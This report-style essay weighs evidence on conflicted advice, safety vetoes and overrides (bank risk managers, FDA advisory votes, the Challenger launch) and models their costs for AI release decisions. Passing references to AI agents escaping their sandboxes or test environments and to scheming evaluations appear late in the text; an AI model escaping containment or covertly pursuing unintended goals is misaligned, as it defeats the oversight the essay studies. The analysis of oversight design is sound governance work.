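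| What the adviser earned money for | Average advice | Average final estimate |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate estimate | $16 | $14 |
| A high estimate, with no disclosure | $20 | $17 |
| A high estimate, with disclosure | $24 | $18 |

The estimators responded to the disclosure by moving further from the advice, and the gap between the advice and their final estimates grew from about $3 to $6. But the advisers had raised their advice by $4, so the estimates still went up. On average, disclosure helped the advisers and hurt the estimators it was supposed to protect. The advisers may have exaggerated to make up for the scepticism they expected, or felt freer to exaggerate once the estimators had been warned.

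At an AI developer, an adviser's conflict of interest is usually obvious from their job. Everybody knows that the head of product wants to launch, so formally disclosing his interests would tell the chief executive little. Knowing how far his earlier forecasts were from the results would be more useful, because the chief executive could then estimate how much to adjust the head of product's advice. The estimators in the experiment knew which way the advice was biased but had to guess by how much.

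Sunita Sah and Loewenstein later studied second opinions and found that advisers with a conflict of interest could give more biased advice when they knew that the person they were advising had access to a second adviser. An adviser may feel less responsible for the result if someone else will check the advice. A product team could similarly describe a launch too favourably because it expects the safety team to raise the objections. The chief executive might still be better off with both opinions than with one, but he would overestimate the benefit if he assumed that the second opinion left the first unchanged.

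Disclosure can have better effects when advisers can avoid the conflict. In other experiments, Sah and Loewenstein found that advisers who had to disclose a conflict were more likely to turn down the arrangement that created it. A product manager can't easily stop being responsible for a product, but a company could stop tying the bonuses of people who write or approve safety reports to launch dates.

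### Facts that only one person knows

Honest advisers can also reach a bad decision together because they talk mostly about what they all know. Psychologists study this with hidden profiles, problems whose best answer becomes clear only when group members share facts that the others don't know.

Suppose three managers are discussing the email assistant. They all know that trial users love it and that a large customer is waiting. Only one knows that testers made it leak mail, only another knows that instructions for the attack are on a public forum, and only the third knows that the company can't recall a message once the assistant has sent it. If every fact counts equally, each manager has two reasons to launch and one to wait, but together they have two reasons to launch and three to wait. If they voted before sharing these facts, they would all wrongly choose to launch.

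In 1985 Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose the best of three fictional candidates for student body president. When every student received all the information, 83% of groups chose the candidate with the best record. When the researchers divided the favourable facts about him among the members, fewer than a quarter of groups chose him, although each group still had all the information between them.

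Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 studies of this kind in a 2012 meta-analysis. Groups mentioned far more of the information all members had than of the information only one member had. Groups facing a hidden profile were about eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members had the full information. Groups that pooled more of what only one member knew tended to make better decisions. Whether groups met in person or communicated by computer made no clear difference.

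Researchers design these problems so that the shared information points to the wrong answer. In many real launches, that information points to the right answer, so the failure rate would be lower. Still, AI developers divide knowledge about danger among specialists. Even if a long report includes all their findings, a finding that only one person in the room understands may get little attention.

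Before anyone recommends a decision, a chair could ask each specialist to share facts the others don't know. This would take little effort, and people would start defending positions later. It wouldn't help if a specialist hadn't realised that a fact was important.

### Assigned and sincere objectors

When everyone seems to agree, a manager can appoint a devil's advocate to criticise the favoured plan, whatever they personally believe. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that this led to better decisions than relying on an expert's recommendation that nobody had criticised. The evidence was less clear for dialectical inquiry, in which people develop a complete alternative plan from opposite assumptions and debate both plans.

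Assigning someone to argue the opposing side may be less effective than real disagreement. In 2001 Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared devil's advocates with people who appeared to hold a minority view sincerely. The sincere dissenters led others to produce more and better solutions. Related work by Nemeth found that a devil's advocate could prompt people to think of more arguments for their original position. These studies mostly measured the ideas people came up with, so they don't show that sincere dissent would lead to the correct decision about a product.

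The results are compatible, because Schwenk compared devil's advocacy with no organised criticism and Nemeth compared it with sincere criticism. A company with no real dissenter may benefit from appointing a devil's advocate. If it already has a worried tester, it should probably let that person speak instead of assigning a colleague to the role.

A head of safety may sincerely oppose a launch, but her colleagues may think that objecting is her job and treat her as a devil's advocate. They might find it harder to dismiss objections from an engineer who built the product and had expected to support the launch, even if the engineer had the same evidence.

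### How well the results apply to executives

*A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023) covers 143 studies, which fall into two largely separate groups. About 82% were laboratory experiments in which students or other members of the public typically received advice from strangers, decided within minutes and earned small sums for accuracy. In the field studies, researchers mostly asked managers whom they had gone to for advice. These studies are closer to an AI developer's situation but provide less evidence about how much weight the managers gave the advice.

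Higher stakes could make a chief executive better or worse than a student at weighing conflicting advice. He has more time to examine the evidence and more reason to do it carefully, because he has more to lose. But he also knows his advisers, will have to work with them afterwards and may have told investors when to expect the product. An experiment with anonymous advice can't measure how these things affect him.

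The little evidence about professionals gives no reason to assume that they take advice better than other people. In the experiment about launching a boiler, 137 Brazilian professionals gave the advice a weight of 0.23, compared with 0.36 for 347 online workers, according to figures in Bailey and colleagues. The professionals may have had good reason to rely on their own experience, and the two groups differed in other ways. Ribeiro and colleagues also cite research in which people with more power paid less attention to an adviser's expertise because they felt more confident and competitive.

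Executives can also choose whom to ask, whereas most participants in judge-adviser studies receive advice automatically. Kämmer and colleagues describe an experiment in which people said they would choose advisers mainly for their competence, but were more likely to approach those who had expressed warm feelings towards them. A chief executive with the same habit would hear less from critics, even those whose warnings were accurate. Field evidence is more encouraging in one respect, because managers tended to seek more advice when they faced more uncertainty.

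Judges in experiments usually estimate a number, so they can compromise between one adviser's 3% and another's 8%, but a launch often requires a choice between going ahead and waiting. A small change in the weight a developer gives each adviser would then make no difference in most cases and reverse the decision in a few. A partial release is something like a compromise, but a good one only if limiting access reduces the particular danger that worries the safety staff.

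In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) work through a fictional robotics company's decision to use an AI coding agent. They propose that whoever makes the decision should be able to explain the safety argument, reason with it, predict what follows from it, challenge it and revise it. They designed tests of these abilities but have not yet tried them on decision-makers, so it isn't known whether a manager who passed would make better decisions.

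A developer could run such a trial with its own managers by giving some of them the full safety and product reports from several past launches with known results, giving others only a one-page summary, and comparing their decisions. It would have to exclude managers who remembered the launches. It would also need to include launches that went well, because otherwise participants would soon learn to recommend delay every time.

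## Does a separate risk function with power to block change outcomes?

Few of the advisers in these experiments could block a decision. Many banks employ risk managers who can, and banks also record which borrowers default. *Playing the Devil's Advocate* (Berg, 2015) uses a large European bank's records to estimate the effect of these managers. When a risk manager had to approve a mortgage, the default rate fell by more than half.

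### Mortgages on either side of a line

The bank paid loan officers according to how much they lent. It paid risk managers a fixed salary and blamed them if too many borrowers defaulted. In the working-paper version of the study, Berg (2014) points out that these incentives make loan officers and risk managers resemble the opposed advocates in Dewatripont and Tirole's theory.

A loan officer typed in the applicant's details, and the bank's software calculated a rating from 1 (best) to 12 (worst) and the loan as a percentage of the property's value. The officer could approve the safer applications alone. For riskier ones, a risk manager who never spoke to the applicant read the file and made the final decision, usually within a day or two. In one case, the risk manager turned down applicants who wanted to buy an old house that clearly needed repairs nobody had budgeted for.

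The risk managers saw the worse applications, so a simple comparison of default rates is misleading. Of the loans they approved, 3.18% defaulted within two years, compared with 2.81% of the loans that officers approved alone. Without the risk managers, the first rate would probably have been even higher.

Berg therefore concentrated on applications close to the cut-off. From May 2009, for loans worth between 90% and 100% of the property's value, the loan officer could approve applicants rated 1 to 5 without a second opinion, but those rated 6 to 8 went to a risk manager. The default rate fell from 4.36% at rating 5 to 2.54% at rating 6, even though applicants rated 6 are slightly worse prospects. There was no such drop before May 2009, when the bank had no cut-off at that point. After allowing for the general trend across ratings, Berg estimated that the risk manager's involvement cut the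 odds of default by about 66%.

He also compared loans over time. Defaults dropped abruptly in May 2009 among the kinds of loan that newly needed a risk manager's approval, but not among the others. From this comparison, he estimated a reduction of almost 60%. The two methods have different weaknesses, so their agreement is reassuring.

Loan officers could have biased the comparison by adjusting the figures to keep a doubtful application away from the risk managers. When Berg used the figures they had first entered instead, the estimated effect fell only from 3.3 to 2.9 percentage points. Such manipulation can still do a lot of damage. *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* reports that it was widespread among loan officers, and that those with poor results manipulated figures more towards the end of the year. An AI developer has a similar problem if it sends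 only some launches to its safety reviewers and the product team supplies the facts that determine which ones.

### What the risk managers' refusals cost

The risk managers approved about 80% of the applications they saw. If 5% of all these loans would have defaulted without their review, and only 2.5% of the approved loans defaulted, then 15% of the rejected loans would have defaulted (80% × 2.5% + 20% × 15% = 5%). Berg concludes that the bank would probably have lost money on the rejected loans, since its margin was only about 1% a year.

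By the same figures, 85% of the people the risk managers turned down would not have defaulted in the first two years. Like the selective adviser in the earlier example, a reviewer can be wrong about most of the cases she blocks and still be worth having if the rest would have done enough harm.

Part of the effect may come from people no longer making proposals they expect to be refused. In a 2014 presentation, Berg compared risk managers to the Catholic Church's devil's advocate, who argued against proposed saints. The devil's advocate knew no more than anyone else but had different incentives. People took more care over whom they proposed, so the Church rarely rejected a candidate. Loan officers may similarly have stopped submitting hopeless applications.

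Berg found no sign that the effect depended on the loan officer's experience or on whether the applicant was already a customer, which fits his explanation that the effect came from opposed incentives. But the bank gave its risk managers a different incentive, a second look at the file and the final decision all at once, so the study can't separate the effects of the three. It compares review by someone who can reject the loan with no review. A risk manager who could only advise might have achieved some of the same reduction, though an officer paid by volume would have had little reason to listen.

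### Risk officers with a title and risk officers with power

Evidence about whole banks is less clear. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) scored 72 large US banking groups on the standing of their risk staff. They looked at whether each group had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was a senior executive and one of the five best paid, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. They also looked at how often the board's risk committee met and whether any of its independent members had worked in finance.

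Banks that scored well in 2005 and 2006 did better in the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. They had fewer bad loans and higher profits relative to their assets, and their shares fell less on the worst trading days. But a cautious bank may both take fewer risks and pay its risk officer well, in which case the officer needn't have caused the better results. Ellul and Yerramilli also found that banks that did badly in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk functions for the next decade, which may reflect a lasting appetite for risk. After further tests, they think that changes in a bank's appetite for risk can't explain the whole pattern, but they admit that the two explanations are very hard to separate.

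A change in the law after the crisis provided a better test. The Dodd-Frank Act and the rules under it required US banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to appoint a chief risk officer as well. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) compared banks that had to make these changes with banks that already complied. Risk fell in both groups after the law passed, but no faster in the banks that had to change. Those that had to appoint a chief risk officer became riskier relative to the others.

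Only 14 banks in the study had to create a committee and only four had to appoint an officer, so the results are imprecise, and the apparent increase in risk could easily reflect something peculiar to those four banks. Still, a bank forced to appoint a risk officer could plausibly give the officer little to do. Balasubramanyan and colleagues mention this possibility, although they wonder whether bank supervisors would have tolerated it.

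Appointing a risk officer can also make things worse. In *The Hazards of Expert Control*, Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017) argue that chief risk officers encouraged banks to buy new and untested derivatives because the officers wanted to maximise profit for a given level of risk. Pernell added in a University of Toronto article that appointing a risk officer may have led other managers to think someone else was handling risk, so they policed their own behaviour less.

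These findings don't contradict Berg's. The risk managers he studied decided on particular loans every day, and the loan officers couldn't bypass them. The law required other banks to create a post and a committee, and a bank can do that much more easily without changing any of its decisions.

### How often the US drug regulator follows its advisers

US drug approvals show how often one decision-maker follows advice it is free to reject. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new medicines, and before some of these decisions it asks a committee of mostly outside experts to vote in public. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) examined all 409 meetings of the FDA's human drug advisory committees from 2010 to 2021. The table gives the results for new drugs.

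| Committee's vote | FDA's position one year later | FDA's position in November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| For approval | Approved 127 of 149 (85%) | Approved 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Against approval | Had not approved 58 of 66 (88%) | Had not approved 40 of 60 (67%) |

The later figures leave out eight votes that the committee superseded by voting again on the same drug.

After one year, the FDA had held back 22 drugs that its advisers supported and approved 8 that they opposed, so it looked more cautious than they were. By November 2022 it looked less cautious, because it had approved 20 drugs that they opposed and was still holding back only 5 that they supported. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (2019) found that the FDA was stricter than its advisers when they disagreed, probably because the study followed the votes, which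 were held from 2008 to 2015, for only one year.

Many of the 20 approvals were therefore not overrides in the ordinary sense. Approval took a median of 700 days after a negative vote, compared with 74 days after a positive one, so a company whose drug was voted down might have had new evidence by the time the FDA approved it. The FDA seldom asked the committee to review such evidence. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of research on the agency, interprets this as a way to avoid outside scrutiny. The FDA may also have skipped meetings because they are slow and expensive, and the counts can't establish its motive.

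Sometimes the advisers voted only to delay approval until trial results arrived. They did this for two cancer drugs, selinexor and olaparib, and the FDA approved both without waiting. It did wait in a similar case, which involved a new use of the cancer drug pembrolizumab. The FDA has also been stricter than its advisers about a drug already on sale, asking for the withdrawal of two uses of another cancer drug, atezolizumab, that they had voted to keep.

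High agreement between the FDA and its advisers doesn't prove that the advisers had much influence. They may have been good at predicting what the FDA would do. The FDA also chooses when to consult them, and it held 50 advisory committee meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021. If it didn't consult them when it expected disagreement, agreement would be high even if they had little influence. OpenAI's leadership can likewise decide on a release without waiting for the Safety Advisory Group.

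### The approval of aducanumab

In 2021 the FDA approved Biogen's Alzheimer's drug aducanumab (Aduhelm), although the agency's advisory committee had voted against it almost unanimously. The FDA used accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug on indirect evidence of benefit while it runs further trials. Several advisers resigned. One of them, the Harvard professor Aaron Kesselheim, said it might be the worst approval decision he could remember, according to the Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Only 6 Percent of Novel Drug Approvals in 2021 Involved Advisory Committee*. Kesselheim also co-wrote Daval's study, but its counts don't depend on his opinion of this drug.

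Medicare then largely restricted its coverage to patients in clinical trials, and few people took aducanumab. In January 2024, Biogen announced it would discontinue the drug and said the decision was not due to doubts about safety or effectiveness. The override ended badly for the company and hurt the FDA's reputation, but these outcomes don't show whether the advisers had judged the drug correctly.

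The reaction was so strong partly because such cases are rare. Citeline's *Advisory Committee Disagreement With US FDA On Approval Decisions* reports only six approvals from 2017 to 2022 that followed a negative vote. People could also react only because the vote was public, whereas nobody outside OpenAI could resign or write an article in protest over a recommendation they had never seen.

A more basic difference between the FDA and an AI developer is that the FDA is a safety regulator and doesn't profit from a drug's sales. When it rejects advice, one body meant to protect patients is disagreeing with another. The head of the drug company most resembles an AI developer's chief executive, but can't overrule either body.

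### The night before the Challenger launch

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's solid rocket boosters, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the sections of each booster, and the engineers feared that cold would make the rings too stiff to hold back the hot gas. They recommended in writing that NASA not launch below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the joints on the coldest earlier flight.

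The engineers made their case in a telephone conference with NASA managers in Alabama and Florida. They used the same data that Thiokol had used to support earlier launches, according to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. Gas had also leaked past a ring on a flight at 75°F, which seemed to weaken the claim that cold caused the leaks.

The engineers' own records supported a stronger argument than the one they made. They had compared temperatures only for flights with damaged rings. Of the 20 flights at 66°F or above, only 3 had any damage, but all 4 flights at 63°F or below did. This pattern wasn't visible in the damaged flights alone, because they included both warm and cold launches. As with the testers who doubted GPT-4o, a warning is much easier to assess if the decision-maker also knows about the launches that went well.

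Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that the data weren't conclusive but showed "things going in the wrong direction", and that the launch would be far outside Thiokol's experience. He testified that NASA found the recommendation unacceptable and asked for more evidence that temperature alone could make the problem worse. The people who wanted to wait therefore had to prove that the launch was dangerous.

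George Hardy, a NASA manager, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch over the contractor's objection, so Thiokol could in practice have blocked the launch. Its staff in Utah left the call to talk privately. Jerry Mason, the general manager, pressed for the launch, according to the Online Ethics Center, which relies on the recollection of Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who opposed it. Mason told Bob Lund, the vice-president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers then decided among themselves to reverse the recommendation, while Boisjoly and other engineers still objected.

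About half an hour after leaving the call, Thiokol told NASA that it now supported the launch. The NASA managers who had heard the dispute didn't report it to the officials who would make the final decision. The Presidential Commission found that those officials didn't know about Thiokol's original recommendation, the engineers' continuing opposition or the recent problems with the rings. They also didn't clearly understand a warning from Rockwell, another contractor, about ice on the launch pad. Challenger lifted off the next morning at 36°F and broke apart 73 seconds later. All seven people on board died.

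The Commission thought it highly unlikely that the officials would have launched if they had known all the facts. It is hard to be certain, because several NASA managers had heard most of the engineers' case and weren't convinced. But the officials would also have learned that the experts still objected after their company had changed its position, which would have given them a reason to ask more questions.

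Thiokol's managers had the power to block the launch, but they had little independence from the people who wanted it, because NASA was their customer. By contrast, the European bank's risk managers gained nothing from an extra loan. A veto may do little good if the person who holds it would be worse off for using it.

### Gradual acceptance or a knowing trade-off?

In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (1996) argues that the launch was a terrible mistake by people who were mostly following NASA's own procedures. Many people had concluded that managers knowingly traded safety for the schedule, and Vaughan at first suspected the same. She told Columbia Magazine (*How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*) that, from the Commission's report, it looked as though "amoral, calculating managers" had ignored the danger, but she changed her mind after studying the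 archives.

She called the process that led to it the normalisation of deviance. Engineers find something the design doesn't allow, such as a scorched O-ring, study it and decide the shuttle can fly anyway. The shuttle comes back safely. When the problem returns, they compare it with the last flight rather than the original design, so a little more damage seems acceptable. After several years, a fault that would once have stopped a launch is treated as routine. Psych Safety's *Normalisation of Deviance (Challenger)* finds the same pattern with the foam that struck Columbia, the shuttle NASA lost in 2003.

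The opposing account has good evidence too. The Presidential Commission found that NASA minimised the joint problems in management briefings and reports as the problems became more serious. Boisjoly, in *Ethical Decisions*, calls the managers' private discussion an unethical way to make the decision. Allinson, in *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, objects that Vaughan makes the disaster seem like routine business carried out by administrators who were merely parts of a machine. It is hard to hold anyone responsible for the disaster if nobody chose badly.

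Vaughan seems to be right about what the managers believed. A day's delay would have harmed NASA very little compared with losing a shuttle and its crew in front of the whole country, so even a ruthless manager would have waited if he had thought a disaster likely. But her account is less convincing as an excuse for what they did that evening. They had an explicit written warning from the people who knew the joint best, and they responded by demanding more proof and moving the discussion to a room where managers would decide.

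The disagreement affects how a veto should be designed. If managers knowingly gamble, giving the power to block to someone who doesn't share their incentives should help. It will help much less if the whole organisation has come to see the danger as normal, because the person with the veto probably sees it that way too. In that case, a limit that staff set before they get used to the fault, and can't relax when making the decision, would be more useful. AI developers may also come to see danger as normal, and OpenAI's on-call staff may have done so when they let a hacking test continue in June 2026.

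### What transfers to AI developers

Berg had more than 76,000 applications, a clear definition of failure (usually a payment 90 days late) and results within two years. An AI developer has none of these for its major releases. If 4% of launches were harmful and a safety veto halved that figure, a researcher would need roughly 1,100 launches with the veto and 1,100 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 20 launches a year, that would take 110 years. The company would also have replaced each model several times within two years of its launch.

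The bank could also learn from its mistakes, because a bad mortgage cost it only part of one loan. It could let some through, count them and adjust the cut-off. The most serious harms that AI developers worry about have never happened, so nobody knows how often to expect them or whether today's tests would give any warning. The finding that risk managers halve defaults therefore doesn't justify predicting that a safety veto would halve catastrophes. The more useful lesson is that someone with different incentives can improve decisions even without better information.

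The FDA usually has results from controlled trials in patients, which measure a drug's benefit and much of its harm before it goes on sale. AI developers mostly test what a model can do and have to guess how people will use it. The Challenger launch is closer to an AI launch, since NASA had only 24 earlier flights and was about to go beyond its experience. But the Challenger warning, like most overruled warnings that become public, is well known because the launch ended badly.

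Berg's method for studying mortgages would suit an AI company's internal research jobs better than its launches, because the jobs are more numerous. OpenAI, for example, probably runs a great many of the agent jobs that now need an approved safety case. If a developer let jobs below some risk score start without approval, it could compare jobs just below that cutoff with those just above it and find out whether the approvals reduce the number of agents that break out of their test environments.

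## What does each kind of override power cost in wrong releases and wrong delays?

The European bank's records don't show whether another rule would have worked better than a veto, and AI developers haven't published enough decisions to answer the question. An invented example can still show what the answer depends on.

### One hundred launches

Suppose a company considers releasing 100 systems, 10 of which would be harmful. Its reviewer flags 8 of the harmful systems and 18 of the 90 safe ones. The company releases everything she doesn't flag, so the 2 harmful systems she misses reach the public however it responds to her warnings.

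If she has a veto, the company holds back all 26 systems she flags, of which 8 are harmful and 18 are safe. If executives instead override half of her flags at random, on average they release 4 of the harmful systems and still hold back 9 of the safe ones. Under escalation, an appeals panel reviews the flagged systems and judges three-quarters of each kind correctly. On average, it releases 2 of the harmful systems and holds back 4.5 of the safe ones.

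We can compare the rules by counting each safe system held back as a loss of 1 and each harmful release as a loss of L, where L is the loss from harm relative to the benefit of a safe release. In the earlier example with a release threshold of 5%, L was 19.

| Rule | Harmful systems released | Safe systems held back | Total cost if L = 19 | Total cost if L = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executives ignore every flag | 10 | 0 | 190 | 50 |
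| Executives override half the flags at random | 6 | 9 | 123 | 39 |
| Reviewer has a veto | 2 | 18 | 56 | 28 |
| Appeals panel decides flagged cases | 4 | 4.5 | 80.5 | 24.5 |

The veto does the least harm when L is 19, and escalation does the least harm when L is 5. Compared with the veto, the panel releases 13.5 more safe systems and 2 more harmful ones, or 6.75 safe systems for each harmful one. The panel is therefore better than the veto only if a harmful release is less than 6.75 times as bad as holding back a safe system.

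Overriding flags by coin toss is never the best choice, because the losses from wrong releases and wrong delays are always halfway between those from following every flag and those from ignoring every flag. Overriding a warning because a rival is about to launch has much the same effect if the rival's plans have nothing to do with whether the system is harmful.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2* gives the company's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) only advisory power, so the results could match any row of the table, depending on how leadership uses the advice. A chief executive who examined each warning and judged three-quarters of them correctly would do as well as the appeals panel.

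When L is 19, a panel has to judge almost 90% of flagged cases correctly to beat the veto, compared with 69% when L is 5. These figures assume that the panel recognises harmful and safe systems equally well. A more cautious panel might keep 95% of the flagged harmful systems off the market and release only half of the safe ones. It would be right in just 64% of cases, but its cost when L is 19 would be 54.6, slightly less than the veto's. A panel dealing with severe dangers should therefore reverse a reviewer only when it is very confident.

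A company that expects to bear only a fifth of the harm may also choose the wrong rule, because it will treat L as 3.8 instead of 19. It would then calculate a loss of 19.7 for escalation and 25.6 for the veto, although the veto is much better when the harm to everyone is counted.

L also differs between launches. OpenAI could withdraw a flattering chatbot within about a day, but no company can recall published weights. A developer could reasonably give its reviewers a veto over releases it can't reverse and use an appeals panel for ordinary updates. Product staff shouldn't decide which launches fall into which group, because they would have the same reason to distort the facts as the loan officers did.

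A short delay does less harm. If three weeks of tests can clear a safe system, each false alarm loses only 3/52 of a year's benefit, and the veto beats escalation even when L is 5, by about 11 to 20. OpenAI acknowledged in November 2026 that its new requirements slow releases. It would be useful to know by how many weeks, and how many of the delayed models needed no changes.

None of these rules stops the release of the two harmful systems that the reviewer missed. When L is 19, those systems account for 38 of the veto's total cost of 56, so better testing could reduce that cost by more than switching from escalation to a veto would save.

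### How people respond to a veto

The table's figures are calculated as if the reviewer flags the same systems under every rule, but she may flag fewer when she has a veto. If she can only advise, a false alarm takes up some of her colleagues' time. If she has a veto, it can block their launch, and they will know she was responsible. Suppose she therefore keeps quiet about a quarter of the harmful systems and a quarter of the safe ones that she would otherwise have flagged. When L is 19, the cost of the veto rises from 56 to 89.5, which is worse than escalation with a candid reviewer. But if she keeps quiet only when her doubts are weakest, most of the flags she withholds will be false alarms, and the veto may work better than if she had raised them all.

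Executives can also weaken a veto by choosing who holds it. If a compliant reviewer flagged only 3 harmful systems and 2 safe ones, the cost would be 135, which is higher than when executives override a candid reviewer at random. Outsiders might not notice, because the company could truthfully report that it had never overruled its reviewer.

It therefore matters who manages the reviewers. In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese as vice-president of research and safety, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). Mark Chen, the chief research officer, wanted safety work to have an earlier and more direct role in launch decisions. That could make the reviewers more effective, since engineers can fix a fault more easily months before a launch than in the week of the launch. The arrangement also means that the head of safety reports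 to someone responsible for research progress. Nothing suggests that OpenAI chose compliant people, and less than three months later it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns.

Purely advisory power has the opposite problem. A reviewer who expects executives to carelessly override half of her warnings may start to flag anything doubtful, hoping they will heed her warnings about the worst systems. Suppose she now flags 9 harmful systems and 51 safe ones. Only 15% of the flagged systems are harmful, compared with 31% before. When L is 5, executives should release a system if its chance of being harmful is below about 17%. They would therefore do best to ignore her warnings, which were useful before she began to exaggerate.

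Theory and laboratory experiments make both reactions plausible, but no one seems to have studied either inside an AI developer. A company could look for them by comparing how often its reviewers raise objections before and after it changes their powers.

### Several people with a veto

Some people want many vetoes rather than one. The online essay *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* criticized OpenAI's structure for treating decisions to proceed and decisions to halt the same way. It proposed requiring all four groups in the process to agree to a risky deployment, and letting any one of them stop everything in an emergency.

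The essay claims that such a rule would have prevented the Challenger launch. It might have done so if the engineers had held the veto. Their employer could already block the launch in practice, but its managers gave in to NASA.

Suppose each person with a veto is as good as the reviewer in the example, and their errors are independent.

| Number of vetoes | Harmful systems released | Safe systems held back | Total cost if L = 19 | Total cost if L = 5 |
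|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 18 | 56 | 28 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 32.4 | 40 | 34.4 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 43.9 | 45.4 | 44.3 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 53.1 | 53.4 | 53.2 |

When L is 19, adding one veto helps a lot, but further vetoes mostly hold back safe systems. When L is 5, adding one veto does more harm than good. The essay partly accounts for this, since it predicts that people who disagree will not always use their veto. However, extra vetoes make no difference if everyone relies on the same test.

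OpenAI adopted a version of the idea in its September 2026 guidelines for reinforcement learning. Several senior managers should review the safety case for a training run, and each should be able to veto it, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The reviewers include a research leader or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Managers who lead the run should also be accountable for its safety case and any incident response, including in their performance reviews.

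This goes well beyond advisory power. But if the reporting lines from July still applied and Glaese reviewed a run as vice-president, two of the vetoes would belong to a manager and her subordinate, so they would hardly be independent. The commentator thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would also give vetoes to the board and members of the technical staff, so that they aren't all held at one level of management. The performance reviews may matter more than the number of vetoes, because they give the people who want the run a reason to look for its faults themselves.

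The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. A head of safety could therefore have a veto over training a model but only advisory power over releasing it. This combination is odd, although vetoing a model's training also prevents its release.

### Putting the burden of proof on those who want to proceed

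A company that requires a safety case no longer releases a system just because nobody has had time to find a problem with it. In the example, suppose the reviewer passed 20 of the 100 systems only because she ran out of time, including both of the harmful ones she missed. If the company held back all 20 as well as the 26 she flagged, it would release no harmful systems and hold back 36 safe ones, at a cost of 36. That is less than the cost of the veto alone when L is 19, more when L is 5, and the same when L is 9. The 18 additional safe systems would wait only until somebody finished the tests.

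*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) explains that a developer can make a safety case for a weak system by arguing that it isn't capable of catastrophic harm. For a more dangerous system, the developer has to argue that the safeguards work or that the system won't use its abilities to cause such harm. OpenAI could no longer make the first, simpler argument about Astra's hacking. The paper described the methods for making these arguments as early-stage, and two years later OpenAI still called full safety cases an aspiration.

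A safety case can also become a formality. Barrett and colleagues warn that time pressure and AI-written documents could together produce arguments that look coherent but that nobody involved really understands. The burden of proof then does little good, because an AI system can write a hundred persuasive pages much faster than a manager can check them.

*OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a post on the Alignment Forum, calls OpenAI's condition for resuming work on a Critical model circular, because the company may continue once it has specified safeguards that meet a standard it has never published. Staff could follow this procedure perfectly and outsiders would still learn nothing about how safe the model was. The post asks companies to publish their criteria before they judge a model against them. This would also help internal reviewers, who can defend a written limit more easily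 than a personal judgement a week before launch.

In December 2026 Altman and Brockman proposed a similar burden of proof for the whole industry. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards whenever a model was about to pass a set capability limit. InfoCom reports that OpenAI would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's figures. A company that measures for itself whether it has reached the limit has some control over when it must show that its safeguards are adequate.

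### Internal auditors and a board for internal use

The legal scholar Jonas Schuett has proposed that AI companies adopt the "three lines of defence" model from other industries. Research and product teams manage the risks of their own work, risk specialists advise and challenge them, and internal auditors check whether this works. The auditors are independent of senior management and report to the board.

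This arrangement doesn't by itself give anybody a veto over a launch. Auditors could, however, supply the numbers assumed in the invented example, such as how many harmful systems the reviewers miss and how often an override is right. If they retested a random 20 of the 74 systems that the reviewer didn't flag, the sample would have a 47% chance of including at least one of the two harmful ones. They could also discover that somebody had skipped a review, as happened with the test of GPT-4 in India. But a company could appoint auditors and ignore them, and the evidence about banks that had to appoint risk officers is not encouraging.

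Stix and colleagues focus on systems that only the developer's own staff use. They propose an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board and an Internal Deployment Team, which would supervise decisions about internal use and enforce the company's policies through technical monitoring and human review. They also propose that the company decide who needs access to its most advanced systems, and test systems for scheming (covertly pursuing goals the developers didn't intend) before staff use them.

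The main benefit of the proposed standing board would be that more decisions get reviewed. OpenAI now has a safety review before internal deployment, so the board would add less there than it would have in April 2025, when it was proposed. The board would also be too slow to stop an agent that can escape its sandbox within an hour, so the staff who monitor the agent would need the power to stop it first and consult the board afterwards.

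### Written reasons for every override

A smaller reform would leave the chief executive's powers alone and require leadership to give a short written reason whenever it rejected a safety recommendation. If this turned random overrides into considered ones that were right three-quarters of the time, the cost when L is 19 would fall from 123 to 80.5. That is probably optimistic, since people can write a plausible reason for a decision they have already made.

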